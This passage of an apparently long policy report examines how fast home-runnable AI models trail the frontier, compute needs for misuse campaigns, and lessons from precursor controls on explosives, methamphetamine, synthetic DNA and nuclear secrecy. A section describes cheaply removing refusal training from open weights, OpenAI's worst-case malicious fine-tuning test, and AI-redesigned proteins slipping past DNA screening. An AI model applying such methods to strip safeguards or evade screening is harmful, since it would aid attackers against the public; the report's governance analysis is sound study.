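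The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but that index combines many tests, including GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so it isn't independent evidence. On LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the lag was 12.4 months.

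For example, OpenAI's o1, one of the first models to reason at length, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in December 2024. Less than eight months later, a Qwen model with about 31 billion parameters scored 53.

Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena fits this warning, since developers can't prepare for users' questions as easily as for a fixed test, though users' votes have problems too. Home models' LM Arena scores were rising by 125 points a year, while frontier models' scores were rising by 80. If those rates continued, home models would overtake the frontier in about two years, so the trend can't be extrapolated far.

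The data end in August 2025, and no later study repeats the whole exercise. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one scale, allows a rough update. In its May 2026 table, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from February 2026 scores 144.9. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released twelve months before the Qwen model, scores 142.0, and OpenAI's o3, released ten months before it, scores 147.3. The lag is therefore still about a year. This estimate rests on one model, whose score has an error range of about ten points. The score is also for the version that Alibaba hosts, which may differ from the one people download.

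Other recent evidence also indicates that home models have improved quickly, but it's weaker on how good they are. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a study that tested more than 20 local models on a million real questions. The share that local models could handle rose from 23 to 71 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Each question needed only a single reply, so the result is little guide to how the models would do on long jobs. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares the best models that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the top score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a model that scores twice as high on such an index isn't necessarily twice as capable.

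Tests of these models have had mixed results. Lasn (2026), in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, tried three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop. Routine jobs, such as pulling data out of sentences and writing small functions, nearly always worked, but the model he tested on precise work, such as database queries and search patterns, often made mistakes. The largest model wrote ten working functions out of ten in 51 seconds without reasoning first, but only five out of ten in 14 minutes with reasoning. Muse Glimmer did well on Meta's own tests of using software tools, but according to AI Central, Artificial Analysis was less impressed when it tested the model independently. None of these models performs at expert level across many domains, so a home user in late 2026 has a useful assistant but not yet a highly capable system.

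### The lag for open models of any size

If open models as a group fell further behind, home models would probably fall behind too, because small models are often compressed versions of large ones. Meta, for example, distilled Muse Glimmer from its closed flagship, Muse Spark. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better than that day's best open model. The gap was 8 points on the capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

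That test is generous to open models, since it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which their developers can't practise on, and because closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also notes that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which makes them look worse in private tests.

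An open model can also be much less capable than the best closed model even when it lags by only a few months. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, but the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

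For hacking ability, which matters more here than general scores, the lag looks a little longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026. *Open-weight models*, a page collecting Epoch AI's work on the subject, put it at 6 to 7 months in October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Most of the models behind these figures don't fit on a gaming card, so a home user would have to wait longer for the same ability.

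### Small models and harmful campaigns

A model can do harm without being near the frontier. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a preprint by a RAND Corporation researcher, examines how much computing power one person would need for several kinds of online abuse, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Puri first measured how quickly models of a given ability were shrinking. He downloaded scores for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and averaged each model's results on six benchmarks into one score. For each date, he took all the models that had passed a given score and found the size that a quarter of them were below. For a score of 35 per cent, that size fell roughly tenfold in a year.

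The tenfold figure has limitations. The leaderboard closed in February 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the "past year" in a paper dated January 2026 must end no later than that February. A score of 35 per cent was also well below the leaderboard's best of 52. Puri's measure is a quartile rather than the size of the smallest successful model, so it depends partly on what people chose to upload. Many new small models scoring just above 35 per cent would lower it even if the best small model had not improved. Puri also warns that developers may have fitted their models to the tests.

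He then took four real cases: a fraud in which criminals posing as employees took over $46 million from the networking company Ubiquiti, the 13,000 automated accounts that posted about Brexit, an app that made fake nude images, and voice-cloning scams. He broke each case into pieces of text, image or audio to generate, measured how much computing each piece took on a V100 (an older data-centre card), and ran many simulations with different message lengths, model sizes and time limits. To allow for error, he multiplied the upper estimates by ten and divided the lower ones by ten. Most of the ranges fell within what one V100 or one high-end Apple desktop chip could do. Ten V100s, which he says cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover the upper estimate for every case.

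The requirement is so low because even the largest Brexit-style campaign in his simulations takes little computation. It has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, written by a 30-billion-parameter model. At two FLOP per parameter per token, that is roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about two hours on an RTX 5090.

Puri also estimated the compute for five ordinary jobs, to see whether a limit on computing could stop the campaigns without affecting legitimate users. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins took 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and training a product recommendation system took 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹. His conclusion that every ordinary job needs more compute than any of the harmful campaigns appears to conflict with his own table, which lists at most 10¹⁴ FLOP for a call centre's daily transcription and at most 10¹⁵ for a company's email screening. By the same two-FLOP rule, even the smallest Brexit-style campaign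 in his range takes 10¹⁶. He is still right that any limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a great deal of legitimate research and business, because harmful and ordinary jobs overlap in size.

The study's main limit is that it measured computing, not whether the campaigns would succeed. Puri accepts that nobody has fully proved models this small can carry them out. He cites experiments in which a model of 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group, and people spotted fake faces and voices only about 60 per cent of the time. But his phishing simulation assumes the criminal has already got into the company's email accounts, which may be the difficult part. All of these campaigns are also harmful narrow use, the lowest of the three levels of ability.

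### Models too large for the home

AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April 2026) that people exaggerate the danger of open models because they forget how much hardware the strongest ones need. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that it gave to only a few partners, and some commentators feared that an equally capable open model would soon follow.

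Lambert guesses that the leading closed models of the time had 3 to 5 trillion parameters and that Mythos might have about 8 trillion. He roughly estimates that serving a model that size would take 100 H100s and cost $10,000 a day, so this report's $10,000 budget would cover one day. He concludes that Mythos-like tools would help the best attackers but would not amount to "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

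The largest open models are smaller than that but still far too large for one card. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, according to Intelligibberish (2026), a blog that follows open models. The table gives the memory needed for the weights alone, at the rates already used.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | RTX 5090s needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
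| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 60 GB | 16 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | 250 GB | 68 GB | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 540 GB | 17 |
| Claude Mythos, on Lambert's guess | 8 trillion | 16,000 GB | 4,320 GB | 135 |

Engineers have found ways around this limit. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter model, contains 24,576 small "experts" and uses ten at a time. Hackaday's *AI On Your Gaming PC* (2026) describes Strata, a free program that keeps the most-used experts on the graphics card and the rest in the computer's ordinary memory. Strata lets a gaming PC with a 12-gigabyte card and 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory run the Qwen model. Strata's developer claims 50 to 90 tokens a second. Hackaday's reviewer found the model decent at finding faults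 in code but confused about who had founded Hackaday. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) reports an experiment that ran a 1.5-terabyte model with only 25 gigabytes of memory, though slowly. Low speed may not matter to someone who wants one good answer, but it would make a task with thousands of steps impractical.

The person could also rent GPUs. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for Kimi K2.6 at four bits. At $3 an hour each, $10,000 would rent them for about 17 days. Renting gives up the privacy of a home computer, but it lets an individual afford to run the strongest open models.

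Lambert's argument also concerns a model's size at release, and later models have often reached the same scores at a fraction of the size. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, had 1.8 trillion parameters. In June 2024, Google released Gemma 2 27B, which is 67 times smaller and fits on an RTX 4090. In Epoch AI's data, it scores slightly above the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on both GPQA-Diamond (36 against 31) and LM Arena (1,286 against 1,275). A model of 8 trillion parameters, shrunk by the same factor, would have 120 billion, about the size that Strata runs on a gaming PC. This is only an illustration, since Lambert's figure is a guess and the next reduction may not be as large.

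The price of reaching a given benchmark score also fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and late 2025, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). Better methods accounted for about a threefold fall each year, and cheaper hardware and competition between sellers accounted for the rest. At that rate, Lambert's $10,000 a day would become $1,000 to $2,000 after a year and $100 to $400 after two. But the cost of running the latest models stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. A person with a fixed budget can therefore match last year's models for less money, but is no closer to affording this year's.

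Lambert reasonably argues that open models keep pace with closed ones on well-known benchmarks but are less reliable on varied, lengthy tasks. If he is right, Gemma 2 27B's scores show less than they seem to. Even Osman (2026), the founder of a company that promotes local AI, predicts in the talk *The Desktop Frontier* that it will take roughly 18 months before one RTX 5090 can run a model as good as GLM-5.2. Since GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.4, from March 2026, home users would then be more than a year and a half behind the closed frontier.

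Lambert is therefore right about the first months after a model appears, but his conclusion weakens each month after that. He partly concedes this when he calls the 6-to-18-month delay before open models reproduce a closed model's abilities "a total blessing", which makes sense only if the abilities eventually spread. He also accepts that hacking may be a line beyond which releasing open models becomes morally doubtful.

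### Safeguards in models that anyone can download

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can remove this training cheaply. A developer who wants to release a model safely therefore has to consider what the model could do if it didn't refuse.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test OpenAI ran before releasing the gpt-oss models. The company deliberately trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. It was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk.

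That comparison is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. Over many releases, it could permit a large total increase in risk, because each new model raises the baseline for the next. The test also covers only the methods the testers had at the time, and a developer can't take the weights back if someone later finds a better method.

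Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on filtered data had much less knowledge of biological threats and were no worse at unrelated tasks. The gap in knowledge persisted even after a good deal of further training on the missing subject. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering gives little protection against a person who already has the right documents. It also suits biology better than hacking, because a model that can write and repair software has learned much of what an attacker needs.

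### Using the lag for defence

*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* (Heim and Pilz, Centre for the Governance of AI) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time. The largest developers benefit most visibly from this, because they are already at the frontier and use the gain to push it further.

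If both effects hold, a dangerous ability appears first in a large company's model and spreads to others later, when the company already has a stronger model. Heim and Pilz call the time in between the critical period. They want developers to use it to warn governments and to build defences with the stronger model, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Their analysis assumes that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements and that each developer's spending stays constant. They note that a company can end the critical period early by releasing its model's weights.

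Judging by the measured lags, an ability that appears in a closed model today might be in an open model in four to eight months and on a gaming card in about a year, or longer if the benchmarks overstate what small models can do. Defenders would have that long to find the flaws, write fixes and get them onto people's computers. Puri points out that many organisations lack the money and skilled staff for this even when a defence exists. The time available starts when the developer finds the ability, so if the company keeps it secret, nobody else can use that time to prepare.

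A recent experiment shows that repairing flaws can help an attacker. The makers of the Firefox browser publish their security fixes before every user has received the update, and a published fix reveals where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Defenders may have had much better models, but these gave them little protection, because the attacker needed only an open model good enough to work backwards from the fix. Protection depended on how quickly users received the update. One person could easily afford to run the experiment, though it was run by researchers and somebody else had already found the flaws.

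In some fields, a better model may not help the defender enough at any speed. Heim and Pilz expect that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, and Puri makes the same point by comparing the release of a pathogen with making a vaccine and getting it to a whole population. Heim and Pilz think governments should act early to delay the spread of such abilities, including by restricting access to compute. Such measures would do little about a model that people have already downloaded and can run at home. Puri suggests protecting the physical inputs as well, because someone whose model has designed a virus would still need a laboratory and materials to make it.

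## Precursor controls on explosives, methamphetamine and synthetic DNA

Governments already guard physical inputs in the way Puri suggests, usually by controlling precursors, which are materials that have lawful uses but are also needed to make a dangerous product. These controls don't restrict knowledge, so anyone can read about the chemistry of explosives in a library, but the law tries to stop people with bad intentions from easily buying the ingredients. Heim's case for governing computing power applies the same idea to AI, since it rests on chips being physical and scarce. The records on explosives, methamphetamine and synthetic DNA give some evidence of how well precursor controls work.

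### Explosives

Terrorists used homemade explosives in attacks in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, Lyon and the Parsons Green area of London between 2015 and 2019, according to a European Commission report published by EU Monitor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) is meant to prevent such attacks. According to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019), the Regulation is supposed to make certain chemicals less available to the public and to ensure that suspicious transactions are detected anywhere in the supply chain.

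The Regulation has two lists of chemicals, restricted and reportable. Private individuals may not buy, import, possess or use a restricted substance above a stated concentration. They may buy reportable substances freely, but sellers have to watch for suspicious purchases of anything on either list. Many of these chemicals are common in farming, cleaning or hobbies, so the limits depend on concentration, which allows shops to keep selling the weaker products that households use.

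A member state can license exceptions, but only up to a second, higher concentration. Applicants must show that they need the strong product. The authority considers whether something weaker would do, how the applicant will store the chemical, and whether the applicant has a criminal record. A licence lasts for three years at most, and the seller must check it at every sale and record the amount sold on it.

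People who need the chemicals for their work don't need a licence. The seller must ask who they are, what trade they are in and what they want the chemical for, and must keep the answers for 18 months in case the police need them. Sellers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction, such as one where the customer can't explain what the chemical is for, to a national contact point within 24 hours. Businesses and licence holders must report significant losses and thefts within the same time.

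It is hard to tell how many attacks these rules prevent, because attacks are rare and someone who gives up after a shop refuses to serve them leaves no record. An earlier EU law, Regulation 98/2013, had applied since September 2014, so all five attacks on the Commission's list happened while it was in force. That law didn't keep the ingredients from everyone determined to get them, though it may have stopped others.

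In its own fairly positive review in 2017, the Commission reported that less of the listed chemicals was on the market and that the authorities were better able to investigate suspicious incidents. But the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2018), wrote that the Commission's evaluation and consultation had confirmed "significant challenges". One was that member states had chosen different systems. Some banned private sales, some issued licences, and others only required sellers to register the buyers of certain chemicals. The 2019 Regulation abolished the registration option.

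The newer rules have applied since 1 February 2021, and Article 21 requires the Commission to evaluate them by 2 February 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019). No evaluation seems to be public yet, so the best official evidence still concerns the law that the Regulation replaced.

In 2018, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found in *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals* that American controls mostly covered the upper part of the supply chain. They left a gap in shops and online, where private buyers get their chemicals. The committee compared bans on private sales, licences, registers of purchases and voluntary training for shop staff, but it was similarly cautious and did not recommend any of the compulsory options outright. Instead, it asked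 the Department of Homeland Security to analyse them more rigorously and called for more government support for voluntary measures.

Reports of suspicious purchases are also useful only if somebody follows them up. In December 2010, Norwegian customs gave the country's security service a list of people who had ordered chemicals from a shop in Poland. The list, which came from the kind of monitoring that precursor laws set up, included Anders Breivik, but the service had not looked into him by the following July, when he killed 77 people.

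### Methamphetamine

The evidence on drugs is much better because enough people use them for researchers to follow prices and hospital admissions month by month. In the 1990s, American methamphetamine producers relied on ephedrine, an ingredient of cold remedies. Ephedrine and its close relative pseudoephedrine were unusually promising targets for control because only nine factories in the world made them, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarises an investigation by the Portland *Oregonian*.

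Until the mid-1990s, distributors of products whose only active ingredient was ephedrine didn't have to keep records or report sales. The Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act ended that exemption. It also let the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) refuse or cancel a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995, the DEA shut down two suppliers that seem to have provided more than half of the precursors reaching methamphetamine producers.

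*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) used this shutdown as a natural experiment. Studies of drug enforcement usually have trouble separating cause from effect because police concentrate on places where drugs are already a problem, so a city with many drug arrests may have a lot of drug use even if the arrests reduce it. The 1995 action avoids much of this trouble because it was large and sudden, and the researchers knew what had caused the shortage. They could therefore compare prices, purity, health and crime before and after it. Their data came from California, according to The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*.

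| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | tripled | back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | fell from 90 to 20 per cent | close to its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | fell 50 per cent | close to their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | fell 35 per cent | close to their old level within 18 months |
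| Felony methamphetamine arrests | fell 50 per cent | close to their old level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55 per cent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no sign of a substantial drop in property or violent crime. Still, the DEA halved hospital admissions by closing two companies. That is a large effect for any drug policy, but it was brief.

Producers recovered because they found substitutes. A law that lists particular chemicals encourages competent chemists to look for unlisted ones. The new record-keeping rules applied to products containing only ephedrine, and pseudoephedrine, a common decongestant, remained easier to get. Congress tightened the rules on pseudoephedrine in 1996, but large traffickers had by then moved much of their production to Mexico. When Mexico banned nearly all pseudoephedrine in 2008, they switched to a different starting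 material.

The European Union has the same difficulty today. The EU's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), announced controls on nine more drug precursors, which apply from 18 September 2026. Eight of them are used to make just four synthetic stimulants. The European Commission has also proposed replacing the EU's drug-precursor laws, and its *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) sets out the case for doing so.

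All this concerns drug production as a whole, including by large traffickers, who have chemists, money and foreign suppliers that one person at home lacks. A later study is more relevant to the individual. In the 2000s, American states began to restrict over-the-counter medicines that people could turn into methamphetamine, typically by moving them behind the pharmacy counter and limiting how much one customer could buy. Because the states acted at different times, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare those that already had a law with those that didn't yet. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent, but the researchers found no evidence that people used less of the drug.

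Both results make sense if the laws mostly stopped small producers. A person who could no longer make methamphetamine in a kitchen could still buy it from a dealer, who got it from a large producer with other sources of precursors. This was a modest success for drug policy, because home laboratories cause fires and poison the people who live there. The 36 per cent is the more encouraging figure for someone worried about what one person can make, because the law affected amateurs.

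Such a reduction is worth most when the dangerous project is already hard for other reasons, so that a catastrophe was unlikely to begin with. If people's independent attempts to build some terrible weapon would produce an average of 0.1 successes over a decade, the chance of at least one success is about 9.5 per cent, and cutting the number of attempts by 36 per cent lowers it to 6.2 per cent. But if the average would have been ten successes, the same cut lowers the chance only from 99.995 to 99.8 per cent. Bostrom found the same difficulty with reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilisation.

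### How suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists no longer have to obtain a gene from the organism it comes from. They can enter its sequence on a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post, but someone might also order part of a dangerous virus this way. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, describes how suppliers try to prevent this.

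The supplier first compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If nothing matches, the order goes ahead. If there is a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the purpose of the work before deciding whether to make the DNA. Vaccine researchers also need pieces of dangerous viruses, so a match doesn't prove bad intent, and the supplier relies largely on the customer check to tell legitimate orders from dangerous ones.

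DNA screening differs from controls on explosives because the order specifies the product, so the seller can check whether it is dangerous. A fertiliser seller can judge only the buyer and the amount, since farmers and bombers buy the same product. DNA screening still depends on software detecting the danger, and an October 2025 study in *Science*, described in Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, found that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past the software in computer tests. The finding led screening companies to issue fixes before the paper appeared.

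Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary group whose members have agreed on a common screening procedure. Gammack calls this largely an honour system and points out that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away. A supplier that skips it may win the order. He wants the government to make screening compulsory, as do the researchers, security experts and former White House officials who signed GEN's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

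Established suppliers have a commercial interest in a compulsory rule, because they already pay a cost that it would impose on their cheaper rivals. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator, among the risks of such policies. That is a good reason for someone outside the industry to write the tests, but it doesn't make Gammack wrong about the incentive to skip them.

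In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, proposes two targets for 2030. It wants more than 80 per cent of companies selling synthetic DNA or DNA-making machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and 90 per cent of those recognised dangerous sequences, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would have a 72 per cent chance of being recognised.

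That figure falls to zero if the buyer knows which suppliers don't check. Monrad and colleagues therefore add a target they call strategic ambiguity, which means that a malicious buyer can't tell from public information which suppliers might let an order through. A buyer who guesses wrong risks being reported to the police. Strategic ambiguity will be hard to combine with certification, though, because honest buyers need to know which suppliers have passed.

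Benchtop synthesizers create a further gap because they let a laboratory make DNA itself instead of sending each order to a supplier. Labmate Online's *New partnerships expand access to on-demand DNA synthesis* (2026) reports that the manufacturer DNA Script has signed distributors for Latin America, Japan and South Korea. Its machine makes short single strands of DNA in a few hours. Such machines are aimed at professional laboratories, and making a working virus takes much more than a short strand. But a seller who checks the buyer once has no later chance to check what the buyer makes.

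### The rules on DNA in late 2026

American policy on screening synthetic DNA orders has moved back and forth. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010, which the industry turned into its own standards, to a revised version in 2023. The government then decided to make screening a condition of research funding. The US health department's ASPR page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, dates the resulting framework to April 2024 and notes that an executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came 15 months after the order's deadline.

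The White House issued the new policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

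NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past their screening. Under earlier policy, suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy also deals with benchtop machines more directly than the 2024 framework did. New machines must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This restores the screening that is lost when customers make DNA in their own laboratories instead of ordering it. Some proposals for graphics cards would similarly control what the equipment can do after it is sold.

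But the policy does not bind private individuals, or companies and laboratories that take no federal money. A supplier that serves customers with and without federal funding may choose to screen everybody, but NTI points out that nothing requires it to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to join. So the rule is weakest for the person at issue here, someone working alone without an institution. It reaches that person only if suppliers find it simpler to screen all their customers.

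*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays further doubts from experts, as reported in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but worried that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers, none of which would see the whole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules on machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. She added that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch, so synthesis is not a complete chokepoint. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days.

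Congress could require every gene synthesis company to screen its orders and customers. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to impose that requirement (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). The House has its own version. In November, NTI hoped the next Congress would merge the two bills and pass the result early in its term. California has also been considering a state law.

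The EU had not settled its rules either. The Commission proposed a European Biotech Act in December 2025, which Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* says is mostly about helping the industry grow but would also add biosecurity safeguards. On 7 October 2026, members of Austria's upper house were still debating the proposal, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026), a parliamentary press release. In Britain, the UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* advises suppliers and their customers on screening, but such guidance carries no penalties.

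National rules may still have effects abroad. Hopkins argues that foreign suppliers who want to sell to American customers could adopt American standards without a treaty. That seems plausible for large companies, which would rather run one system than two, but this incentive would not affect small suppliers with no American customers.

### Whether AI chips behave like precursors

The comparison with AI looks quite different for the thousands of chips in a data centre and for one card in a home computer.

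| Property | Explosives precursors | Ephedrine | Synthetic DNA | Data-centre AI chips | Gaming cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does use consume it? | yes | yes | no, laboratories can copy it | no | no |
| Amount a dangerous project needs | often more than a household would buy | more than a patient would buy | very little | thousands, to train a frontier model | one, to run a small downloaded model |
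| Innocent uses | farming, cleaning, industry | cold remedies | much of modern biology | AI services and research | games, design, video |
| Suppliers | very many shops | nine factories, many pharmacies | many companies, plus benchtop machines | a few chip makers | a few chip makers, millions of owners |
| Can people copy the finished product? | no | no | yes, if it is a virus that spreads | yes, once someone has the weights | yes, once someone has the weights |

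Bomb-makers and drug producers use up their ingredients and have to buy more, which gives sellers repeated chances to refuse or report a sale. Stocks bought before a control begins also run out. A graphics card, however, keeps working for years. At the rate calculated earlier, one RTX 5090 supplies about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP over five years, and a limit on new sales would not affect cards people already own. The American DNA policy has the same problem with older benchtop machines. Rented computing is closer to a precursor because customers must keep buying more hours, so customer checks by cloud companies fit this model better than checks at the point of sale for graphics cards.

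The size of a hardware order is a strong sign of a large training run. Training GPT-4 would take around 1,600 H100s a full year at 40 per cent utilisation, and no private hobbyist buys that many. A seller or a government could notice such an order as easily as a chemical company would notice a householder ordering a tanker of acid. Running a downloaded model takes only one card, so the order looks the same as a gamer's. DNA suppliers have the same problem, because a dangerous order can be as small as a harmless one, and they handle it by checking the sequence. A shop selling graphics cards has nothing equivalent to check, because the buyer chooses what to run after the purchase and can change that choice at any time.

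When a product has common innocent uses, even an accurate background check can flag many innocent buyers. Suppose that ten million people buy powerful graphics cards and that one in a million of them is dangerous, the proportion Bostrom uses for people who would destroy civilisation. A check that caught all ten dangerous buyers and wrongly flagged only one innocent buyer in a thousand would still flag about 10,000 innocent people. The EU's rules on explosives avoid much of this problem by letting the public keep buying weaker chemicals, which are good enough for most household jobs. Graphics cards can't be divided so easily, because drawing a detailed game takes much the same arithmetic as running a language model.

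Judged by the number of suppliers, chips look easier to control than any of the precursors, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Ephedrine came from only nine factories, yet the price of methamphetamine was back to normal four months after the DEA closed the two precursor distributors. A new distributor needs little more than a warehouse and a source, whereas a new factory for advanced chips takes years and many billions of dollars to build, so a cut in chip supply would probably last much longer. It would hurt large developers first, since they constantly need new chips. A person at home could keep using an old card or buy one second-hand.

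The last property weakens the comparison most. Someone has to make every bomb and every gram of methamphetamine, so a control that stops a third of production cuts the supply by about a third. Stopping a third of AI developers would not cut the number of people with a powerful model by a third, because anyone can copy published weights. The closure of home methamphetamine laboratories in the 2000s is partly comparable, since their former owners could still buy the drug from other producers. But a dealer needs new supplies every week, while a developer needs to release a model only once.

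A contagious virus can also copy itself, but screening DNA orders still makes sense because it happens before the first copy exists. Similarly, limits on chips could do the most good before anyone has trained and released a dangerous model. These limits would have to apply to companies with thousands of chips.

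## Controls on weapon designs and encryption code

Chemicals run out, but people can use a file as often as they like and still share copies. American governments have nonetheless tried to control hydrogen bomb designs, encryption programs and files for printing guns. The results are a guide to what might happen if a government tried to restrict AI weights or the algorithms behind them.

### Nuclear weapon designs

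Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons counts as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, whereas most official secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. This rule is known as "born secret". The Act calls the information Restricted Data, which includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and on the production of nuclear material, unless the government has declassified it. The government argued in a brief quoted in the New York Law Journal that even a journalist's own original work could be Restricted Data.

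Howard Morland, a journalist, wrote an article for *The Progressive* magazine explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He said he had used only unclassified sources. The government asked a court to stop publication, and Judge Robert Warren granted the request in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Such an order is a prior restraint, which prevents publication instead of punishing the publisher afterwards. American courts strongly presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

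Warren accepted the evidence of Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, that the article contained ideas not found in the public literature. He saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but people could later repair that damage, whereas wrongly letting it publish could lead to nuclear war. He called this a "disparity of risk". He also likened the article to a report of troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had said in 1931 a government could suppress.

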